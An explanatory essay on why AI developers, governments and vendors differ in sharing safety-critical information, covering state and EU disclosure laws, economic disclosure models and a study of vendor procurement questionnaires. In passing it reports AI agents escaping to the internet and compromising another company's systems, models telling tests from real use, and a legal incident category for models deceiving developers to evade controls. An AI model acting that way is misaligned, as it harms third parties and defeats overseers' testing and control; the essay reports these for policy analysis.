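# Why companies, governments and other parties differ in their willingness to share safety-critical information about AI systems

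## What safety-critical information is, who holds it and who can demand it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have information that regulators, customers and the public need to judge the dangers of AI systems. A developer may have learned in testing, for example, that its model can help an intruder break into a hospital's network, or that a safety filter fails in some languages. Developers differ widely in how much of this information they share, with whom and how soon. Some governments require companies to disclose it by law, while others rely on promises, and governments that collect it may keep it confidential.

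Safety-critical information means the facts about an AI system that someone needs in order to judge or reduce the serious harm it could do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort it under three heads: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. (Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the scheme comes partly from the side that would have to do the reporting.) A finer division into six kinds makes it easier to see what a company has told and what it has left out:

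- Training and computing power. An example is the number of calculations that went into training a model, which decides whether some laws apply to it at all.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen.
- Test results: how often a model succeeded in breaking into a practice network, say, and what tools and time the testers gave it.
- Safeguards. A developer might have a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and know how often testers get past it.
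- Internal use, as when a company puts an unreleased model to work on its own software for months.
- Incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

A test result is only evidence of a model's capability, and it can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 government summit, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. A score is also hard to use without the method behind it. Sources differ on what counts as an incident. Kolt and colleagues include "near misses", harms that could have happened but did not. The public AI Incident Database, which held more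 than 2,000 reports when they wrote, covered only tangible harms, and the laws described below mostly have the same limit.

### Why the developer knows more

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. With AI, the better-informed party is usually the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It chose the data, trained and tested the model, and keeps the logs. Outsiders can generally only use the finished product through a chat window or a programming interface. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that come out of training, so outsiders can run their own tests, but they still do not learn what the company's testers found. The asymmetry is greatest for models used only inside the company, because outsiders who do not know that a model exists cannot ask about it.

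This deficit has hurt regulators. As Kolt and colleagues point out, early drafts of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, left out general-purpose models. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have the power to conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. The asymmetry also affects who has to report. American state laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the developer is the one who knows how much was used. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, reflects this difficulty by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, with a preference for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

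Developers do not hold all the safety-critical information, though, because customers who have built a model into their own products may see it fail first. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that after OpenAI's July disclosure, outside researchers identified further incidents, allegedly involving agents with links to the company. When a company provides no information, it may be withholding it or may never have learned of the problem.

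Disclosing some facts also does harm. SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds are reasonable, since a full account of how a company trained its model helps competitors, and a map of its network defences helps anyone who wants to steal the weights. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient for the developer. The statute partly addresses this by requiring the developer to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and to keep the full text for five years.

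### Who wants the information, and what for

Members of the public want to know whether they can trust a product and whether anyone competent is overseeing the company behind it. Regulators need information to decide which models a law covers, whether a developer has broken it and what rules to write next. Government testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), want the model itself, preferably before release, and the company's own test results, so they can check those results and look for what the company missed.

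Paid evaluators are outside specialists whom a developer hires to test a model or audit its procedures. They need much the same access as a government tester, but the company they examine is also their client. Rival developers have a good reason to want information about a failure, since their own models may share the weakness, but they may also want other information for competitive advantage. Customers who build on a model need to know its limits, known faults and conditions of use. The EU AI Act entitles companies that integrate a model into their systems to documentation, which is set out in an annex listed by the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024).

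Who should receive safety-critical information depends on what the information is. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The public can use that conclusion and the news that the safeguards exist, but has no use for the questions that drew out the most helpful answers, and publishing those would make them available to novices. A government tester with biologists on its staff needs those questions to repeat the test. A rival company needs to know what kind of request got past the filters. A customer with a homework app mostly needs to know that the model may refuse some biology questions.

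Suppose the testers had found instead that the model deletes files when it misreads an instruction. Customers should then be told everything before anyone else is, and secrecy would protect only the developer.

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different levels of detail. It works only if the information can be clearly divided by audience, which is not always possible. Kolt and colleagues would share training details only with governments, and findings on risks and safeguards with governments, rivals and independent experts. They concede that a technique for making a model behave safely falls into both categories, because it also makes the model more capable, and they leave open who should see it. They also say that a government agency given this fuller access should be able to keep the material secure, understand it, act on it and stay impartial, and they think governments have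 yet to build that combination of abilities.

### What the law can compel

Three American states, the European Union and Australia have laws that compel some of this disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 and takes effect in two stages, in 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

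In Europe, the main duty to share this information comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives its start date as 2 August 2025. Providers report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A compliance website's page on the *EU AI Act* puts the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

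Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, picks particular companies and sends each a transparency notice, a legally enforceable set of questions. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* covers notices it sent in October 2025 to four providers of AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
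| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and a report on each new model; critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Framework and model report: the public. Incidents and summaries: Office of Emergency Services | Model report: by release. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent. Summaries: every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
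| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours as above. Statement: every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours as above. Statement: yearly. Audit report: 30 days after the developer receives it | As in New York |
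| EU AI Act, duties in force | Providers of models with systemic risk, who may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show compliance | Serious incidents and corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, in force | Any online service provider that receives a notice | Compliance with the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations | eSafety, which can publish summaries | Once, or at regular intervals | Civil penalties |

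A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The three state laws define this and most other terms in nearly the same words, which supports the view in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that a common model is emerging among the states. Wiley's lawyers describe New York's law as "another unique state standard", and the differing deadlines for reporting incidents support that view. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company that waits to finish its investigation may already be late.

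All three states have the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury follows;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single event;
3. the developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt;
4. a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

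The threshold for an incident of the first kind is high. A theft of the weights that injures nobody does not meet it. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta (2026) judged in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the year's escapes by AI agents had clearly met it.

The EU's term, "serious incident", covers different events from California's. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises it as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death would count in the EU, but in California it would normally have to result from stolen weights or a loss of control. A model that deceives its developer without harming anyone might count only in California. It is unclear whether the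 EU term covers cyberattacks that cause none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance is not binding. Two honest companies that had similar incidents in a year could easily file different numbers of reports.

A company with a turnover of $20 billion risks a fine of up to $600 million in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, includes among the grounds for the European fine supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request from the Commission. The American laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith. They require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers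 can be fined for failing to do so. Large developers can also be fined for departing from their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks loose.

The California and New York legislatures justified their laws by finding that not all developers voluntarily gave consistent and sufficient information, but the laws standardise the topics developers must cover more than what they must say about them. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but each company sets its own thresholds. California's incident form has four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it arose from internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

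Little of what the states collect will reach the public. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The states will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but nobody will be able to use these to compare companies. Illinois gives auditors access to unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. State officials have a right only to a redacted version of the resulting audit report. An auditor paid by the developer may therefore see more than the regulator. As a safeguard, the law bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

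Much other information sharing remains voluntary. Providers may use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they do not have to. In Australia, eSafety can also send an information request, which it "expects" a company to answer within 30 days, but it describes only its notices as enforceable. California encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before any state required them to. British government testers' early access to new models also grew out of company commitments. By contrast, the European Commission can fine a provider that denies it access to a model for an evaluation. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to warn its rivals.

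In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits, but no federal law clearly requires them to report an AI system's escape. Merken and Scarcella list general rules that might apply. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. A developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if no data leaked, no investors lost money and no customers were injured.

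## What economic theory predicts about who discloses and who stays silent

When the law lets a developer withhold a test result, the developer must weigh what it would gain by disclosing the result against what it would lose. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly in sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. They first concluded that a seller should gain nothing by staying silent. Much of the later work explains why companies stay silent anyway, and these explanations imply different patterns of answered and unanswered questions when a regulator sends several companies the same questionnaire.

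### Unraveling

Suppose every AI developer has a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, but customers don't, so their trust in a company equals the score they expect it to have. Every company wants as much trust as it can get. Publishing a score costs nothing, customers can check it, and nobody can publish a false one.

Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and at first no company publishes its score. Customers then expect the average, 50, from all of them. A company with a score of 90 does better by publishing, and so does every other company above 50, so they all publish. Customers can work out that the remaining companies score between 0 and 50, so they expect 25 from them. A company with a score of 40 now does better by publishing too. Once every company above 25 has published, customers expect 12.5 from the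 rest, then 6.25, and so on. In the end, only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved that buyers' inferences push even a monopolist to disclose the quality of its product. In his example, a seller offers closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers need no past experience of the seller to reason this way, since they only have to ask who would gain from choosing those words. By the same logic, a developer that states only that its model passed "most" of its safety tests should expect readers to assume it passed a bare majority.

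Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind. He acknowledged that the result requires the buyer to be able, in effect, to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts themselves.

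If these conditions held for AI, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying. Legislators in California and New York found voluntary disclosure patchy, so at least one condition must fail.

### Costs, and companies with nothing to show

The simplest repair is to assume that disclosure has a cost. Boyan Jovanovic did this in 1982, and Robert Verrecchia followed in 1983. A disclosure cost is any harm to a company from revealing a fact, including lost trade secrets, legal exposure, damage to its reputation and staff time. Suppose this cost is 20 points of trust for every company, whatever its score.

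Let *T* be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it keeps *T* − 20. If it stays silent, it joins all the companies below *T*, whose average is *T*/2. Setting the two equal gives

*T* − 20 = *T*/2, so *T* = 40.

Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing a score costs the equivalent of 20 points. Companies that score below 40 stay silent, so customers expect a silent company to score 20, the average for that group. A company with a score of 35 would keep only 15 after paying to publish, so it prefers to be taken for a 20. A company with a score of 45 would keep 25, so it publishes. With evenly spread scores, the threshold is twice the cost, so nobody publishes when the cost reaches 50 points. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) restates the general result that a higher fixed cost raises the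 threshold. It also reports Verrecchia's later finding that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does a company more harm.

A blank could therefore mean anything from 0 to 40, rather than only the worst, as it would under unraveling. A company with a mediocre but tolerable record leaves the same blank as a dangerous one. The model doesn't show how large the cost is in practice, and vendors' own accounts are a better source for that.

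In 1985 Ronald Dye described another obstacle to disclosure, which exists even when disclosure is free. Some companies have no evidence to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) summarises Dye's model as one in which a sender who has evidence can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none.

Take 100 companies, of which half have never run the test. The untested 50 are silent because they have to be, and their average score is 50. Of the 50 that did run the test, those below some score *T* also stay silent. There are *T*/2 of these, and their average score is *T*/2. A tested company is indifferent when its own score equals the average of the whole silent group:

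*T* = (50 × 50 + *T*/2 × *T*/2) / (50 + *T*/2)

Multiplying out gives *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is *T* = 100√2 − 100, or about 41.4. So about 21 tested companies stay silent along with the 50 untested ones, and 29 publish. Customers expect a score of 41 from every silent company, so they underestimate the untested companies, which average 50, and overestimate the silent tested ones, which average about 21. Even if only one company in ten is untested, tested companies with scores below about 24 still stay silent.

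Real companies face both obstacles. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a formula that combines them. If disclosure costs 20 points and half the companies are untested, the threshold is about 63, so fewer than 40% of companies with a result would publish it.

Bertomeu and colleagues also argue that the two models are versions of one theory, in which each company has a disclosure cost that only it knows. The theory reduces to Verrecchia's model if the cost is the same for every company, and to Dye's if it is zero for some and infinite for others. They fitted the general version to companies' earnings forecasts and estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the simple models rule out. This suggests that AI developers would publish some poor results and withhold some good ones, rather than follow a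 clean cutoff at 40 or 41.

### Claims that nobody can check

The argument so far assumes that published claims are true, or that readers can find out if they are false. Suppose readers cannot check a company's score and there is no penalty for publishing a false one. A company with a score of 10 will publish 90. Customers know this, so they ignore all the figures and expect 50 from everyone. Grossman accepts that, without some other signal, the best and worst sellers would receive the same price. Many claims about AI safety are close to this case. If a company says its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, an outsider without access to the model can hardly check the claim, and even an honest test can mislead.

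Grossman proposes warranties as a solution for buyers who may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down. In his model, a seller who offers less than full compensation for breakdowns reveals that its cars are low quality, so all sellers offer full compensation. An AI developer could promise compensation for deleted files or leaked data. It could hardly do so for a catastrophe that causes several billion dollars of damage, because the promise would be worth no more than the company's assets at the time.

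A regulator that sends a company a questionnaire can usually check each fact the company reports, but cannot tell what the company has left out. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the seller's facts, and shows that the seller can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run ten tests, with scores that fall at random between 0 and 100, and the form has room for three. The three best scores can be expected to average about 82, compared with 50 for all ten. A sensible reader allows for this by assuming that each of the seven missing scores is no better than the worst one on the form.

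That correction works only if the reader knows there were ten tests, and Milgrom did not explore the case where the reader doesn't know the number. A rival that ran a hundred tests on an equally safe model could fill the same three boxes with scores that average 98. Both forms would be complete and truthful, but comparing them would be useless. Jiang studies a similar problem, in which a new hedge fund shows investors only the recent part of its trading record. Investors do not know when trading began, so they can never be sure that they have seen the whole record. In Jiang's solution, the fund sometimes publishes a stretch that includes poor early returns it could have cut, so a few bad results in a report do not prove that the report is complete.

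Unraveling also requires customers to be suspicious of silence. Suppose again that disclosure is free and every company has been tested, but that a quarter of customers treat a silent company as average. If companies care about their average trust across all customers, those scoring below 20 now stay silent. A company scoring 20 gains nothing by disclosing, because a quarter of customers expect a silent company to score 50 and the rest expect 10, which averages to 20. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* contains a similar result, in which a small fraction of naively optimistic consumers weakens the incentive to disclose and raises profits on both safer and less safe products.

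Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, question a more basic assumption, that the party with the information gains by being fully understood. A buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly what a product is worth to her will be charged exactly that. In such settings, full disclosure, partial disclosure and silence can all be stable outcomes. Their examples are pricing, insurance and bargaining over policy, but a regulator could put an AI developer in a similar position. If the regulator responds to full information by imposing the strictest conditions the developer can bear, even a developer with good results has little reason to disclose them.

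### A warning that also helps a rival

In these models, the company worries about what its audience will think of it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) adds a competitor that also sees what the company discloses. A lab that finds a dangerous capability can publish a warning so that defenders can patch software or tighten filters. But advanced models produce dangerous findings more often than weak ones do, so the warning is also evidence that the lab is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up.

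In Ding's model the lab knows three things that the rival does not: whether it has found a hazard, whether its research is advanced, and what a warning would cost to prepare. It can warn only if it has real evidence of a hazard. The rival sees either a warning or nothing, and then keeps to its schedule or accelerates. With no warning it keeps to its schedule. The rest depends on these quantities, shown with values for a worked case:

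- *q* = 0.6 is the share of dangerous findings that occur in advanced labs.
- *u* = 0.4 is how probable it must be that the lab is advanced before accelerating pays for the rival, given that the hazard is now confirmed.
- *K_L* = 1 and *K_H* = 2 are the losses that a less advanced lab and an advanced lab suffer if the rival accelerates. The advanced lab has a lead to lose.
- *C* = 5 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. The actual cost falls anywhere between 0 and 5 with equal likelihood.
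- *b* = 1.5 is what the lab gains from warning. It includes the benefit of the defenders' work and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or a safe harbour (a legal promise of leniency for prompt reporting).

A lab warns if its gain exceeds the cost of preparing the warning plus the expected loss from the rival accelerating. If the rival accelerates after a warning with probability *x*, advanced labs therefore report a share (1.5 − 2*x*)/5 of their dangerous findings, and less advanced labs report (1.5 − *x*)/5.

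What will the rival do? If it never accelerated, both kinds of lab would report 30% of their findings, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs. That is above 40%, so accelerating would pay. If it always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 2 to gain 1.5 and would never warn. Every warning would then come from a lab that was not worth chasing. The only stable outcome is for the rival to accelerate some of the time, just often enough that exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced labs:

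0.6(1.5 − 2*x*) / [0.6(1.5 − 2*x*) + 0.4(1.5 − *x*)] = 0.4

This gives *x* = 0.54, so the rival accelerates after about 54% of warnings. Advanced labs report about 9% of their dangerous findings and less advanced labs about 19%, though both hold the same evidence.

If a government raises the reward so that *b* is 2, advanced labs report 11% of their findings and less advanced labs report 26%. The rival accelerates after 71% of warnings. It still believes, correctly, that 40% of warnings come from advanced labs, because its more frequent acceleration deters just enough advanced labs from reporting to keep that share constant. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and then to an acceleration rises from about 7% to 12%. An official who counted the warnings and checked who had sent them would miss this increase and conclude that the policy was working.

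Whether the extra warnings are worth it depends on why labs send them. If a lab's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall, since a lab would not send a warning that made an accident more likely. This guarantee no longer holds when labs also receive outside rewards. In Ding's own numerical example, which uses different values from those above, raising *b* from 4 to 7 changes the effect of warnings from a small fall in the probability of an accident to a larger rise.

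If a lab could report confidentially, only to defenders and for the same reward, both kinds of lab in the worked case would report 30% of their findings and the rival would learn nothing. More realistically, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders and is worth a little less to the lab. If its value is 1.3 and labs can choose between the two channels, less advanced labs keep warning in public and now report 28% of their findings. Advanced labs report 26%, about half of those confidentially. The rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings. If it did so more often, every advanced lab would switch to the confidential channel, and public warnings would come only from less advanced labs, which give the rival no reason to accelerate. Advanced labs still account for 40% of public warnings.

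All this requires a secret channel that does not leak and is worth not much less than a public warning. In the worked case, labs would ignore the channel if its value fell below about 0.43. The model also includes only one rival. With several rivals whose costs differ, a higher reward would somewhat raise their estimate of the lab's progress. Rivals must also be able to close the lead, because news of an unbeatable lead would discourage them and give advanced labs a reason to disclose it.

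There is still little evidence that AI companies behave this way. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published summaries of the model's test scores, so competitors did not have to infer its abilities from the warning alone. A better-documented case of rivalry does not involve safety. OpenAI reported that it had begun work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

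### What compulsion does to testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring companies to publish everything they find can discourage them from testing. In its model, a firm decides whether to pay for a test before it decides what to disclose. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure forces it to publish the bad result too, which makes a test less valuable, so fewer firms run one.

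The safety scores from 0 to 100 show the size of the effect. With half the companies untested and disclosure voluntary, silence is worth 41.4 points. A company that runs the test gets its own score if that is higher and 41.4 if it is not, which averages 58.6. It would therefore give up as much as 17 points to run the test. Under compulsory disclosure customers know that a silent company really is untested, so they expect 50 from it. A company that runs the test also gets 50 on average. The test is worth nothing to it. (In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model it keeps some value, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price.)

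Compulsory disclosure therefore makes companies reveal more of what they know, but it may also lead them to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which. Compulsory disclosure would be better if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. AI legislators have the same difficulty. When they require a developer to publish a framework, it describes tests that the developer chose.

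They also assume that the state can sometimes discover whether a firm has run a test, because it can compel testimony under oath. Without that power, a firm can test in secret and claim ignorance, and the supposedly compulsory system becomes Dye's voluntary one.

Liability also affects whether firms disclose. If a firm pays only when it has been careless, it takes proper care, never pays, and still has the same reasons for silence. If it pays for all harm regardless of care, customers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk, so disclosure rules make no difference to them. But when customers can protect themselves, a firm that pays for all harm gains by telling them even bad news. For example, a developer that had to pay for every file its model deleted would tell customers to keep backups. This reasoning applies less to harms too large for the company to pay for, which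 are the harms that the laws on catastrophic risk address.

### Predictions that evidence can test

A company should answer fully if its results are good, publishing them has few drawbacks for it, and outsiders already know that it has something to report. In Ding's model, it should also have no lead to protect. This condition can conflict with the others, because a company at the front of the field may have both the best safety results and the most to lose from talking about danger. If companies stay silent because they fear rivals, the most capable developers should be the least forthcoming about dangerous capabilities but no worse than others on subjects that reveal nothing about progress. If they stay silent because their results are bad, companies with poorer safety, as measured by someone other than the company, should leave more questions unanswered.

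The models can also help predict which questions will go unanswered, and the table applies them to the six kinds of safety-critical information. These predictions are extrapolations, because none of the economists wrote about questionnaires.

| Subject of the question | Expected answer if disclosure is voluntary | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training and computing power | Blank, or given only in confidence | Rivals can use it, and most customers do not ask for it |
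| Dangerous capabilities | General statements, vaguest from developers with a lead | Details reveal progress |
| Test results | A few good scores, with little on how many tests the company ran | Readers cannot tell what is missing |
| Safeguards | A description, without the failure rate | Failure rates are bad news and also help attackers |
| Internal use | Blank | Outsiders do not know that there is anything to report |
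| Incidents | Full if an outsider saw the event, otherwise blank | The company can pass for one that had no incident or noticed none |

A rule that only forbids companies from leaving answers blank is likely to produce vague answers unless somebody checks them. Requiring a company to state whether it ran a given test, with a penalty for lying, is a small demand that should have a larger effect. A company that ran the test can then no longer pass as one that didn't, so unraveling can start again even if disclosing the result stays optional. If a law requires companies to publish test results but not to run tests, the number of tests should fall or grow more slowly.

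Mandatory disclosure should also increase the number of known faults, even if conduct does not get worse. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* covers 53 countries that began requiring companies to report on their environmental, social and governance record. After the rules came in, outside monitors caught more misleading claims, especially by large and visible firms and in countries where the press and civil society were effective. A rise in AI incident reports after a new disclosure law would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

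The best way to tell the explanations apart is to compare what a company discloses publicly with what it tells a regulator that is bound to secrecy. If the company answers a question only for the regulator, it was probably worried about rivals, attackers or public opinion. If it doesn't answer the regulator either, it may fear what the regulator would do with the answer, or it may never have run the test.

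## A procurement questionnaire studied from both sides

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how vendors filled in the AI FactSheet, a form that American state and local governments give to companies that sell them AI products. It uses many vendors' answers to the same questions and some of those vendors' accounts of how they answered. A researcher needs both to find out why companies leave questions blank. The products are mostly things like chatbots for residents and software that reviews building permits, so the answers have little to do with catastrophic risk. But an official choosing a chatbot has much the same problem as a regulator examining a frontier model, because most of the evidence comes from the company that made or sells the product.

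### The form and the people who wrote it

In 2023 the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data. Vendors were "hesitant to provide the information", according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, and staff in other agencies had met the same reluctance. About 50 agencies held a first meeting that November. The coalition that grew out of that meeting published the FactSheet in March 2024. Kim and Kesari (2026) report in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that the coalition has more than 3,000 members in 900 government agencies.

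Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe the kind of refusal that the form was supposed to end. An agency was comparing rival bids for translation software, and one vendor said that its accuracy figure was proprietary. The agency's whole task was to compare the products' performance. (Doty works on AI for San José, which leads the coalition.)

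The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions, which vendors answer in text boxes with no set format. Many of them combine several questions. "Training Data" covers how the vendor trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds more and whether it obtained all of the data legally. "Performance Metrics" covers what the metrics are, how well the system currently does on them and how a customer can monitor performance. Others cover biases, the conditions in which the system works badly, and whether anyone has studied its accuracy or its effects on different groups, but none of the 23 covers past incidents.

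No law requires vendors to fill in the form, but they must complete it to join the GovAI Coalition or to sell to some member agencies. Vendors could also pledge to "proactively share information about our AI systems" on the coalition's original registration form, *General Vendor Information*. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each agency to judge whether the answers are good.

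### What the researchers did

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025, some public and some with restricted access. Two members of the team scored each form separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, that runs from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific, substantive information). They scored four subjects: what the product is for and where it should not be used, how the company governs its AI, training data, and evaluation. Vendors still got credit for test results they had entered under the wrong one of several related questions.

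The researchers also interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in total. Nine worked for or advised vendors, and ten worked for public agencies. The researchers asked them to go through the form and explain how they filled it in or read it and which parts gave them trouble.

The interviewees had already chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and the team found them partly through existing contacts, so the average vendor may well be less forthcoming than this group. None of the vendors had more than 200 staff, and one was a single person. The interviews therefore can't show how a large developer's answers would be affected by its lawyers, its communications department and its bigger reputation to protect.

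### What vendors wrote

Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark, 10 got the middle one and 7 got the highest. Answers about performance were worse still, as 21 forms reported no results and no form got full marks.

Of those 21 forms, 18 mentioned a metric but gave no number for it. The form's design may be partly to blame, because a vendor can fill the "Performance Metrics" box by writing "word error rate", which answers the first question in the box but not the second. Similarly, on training data, one vendor of software that detects objects in city streets said it had collected its images legally but did not describe them.

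Real answers from the study show the differences between the marks:

| Mark | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object detection: datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | Staff chatbot: "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | Residents' chatbot: web pages that its government customers had already published | Staff chatbot: precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, with no account of the test |
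| 3 | Writing assistant: a random, anonymised sample of text from users with free accounts | No example |

The uninformative answers took several forms. Some vendors left the box about responsible AI empty or filled it with a broken link. Others gave generic answers that would fit almost any product, such as a claim to have trained on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". Some answers were marketing. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations", and another reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" as its measure of performance. That figure is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports contain mistakes.

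Even the answers with numbers were hard to use. Several vendors gave an overall score but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset. A chatbot that scores 80% on its maker's questions could easily be better than one that scores 90% on a different maker's questions, if the first set was harder.

The researchers also did not check whether any of the answers were true. Detailed answers score higher under the rubric, so a vendor that made up an accuracy figure could outscore one that admitted it had never measured accuracy. The low marks are therefore better evidence than the high ones, because an answer with no information is useless whether or not the vendor was honest.

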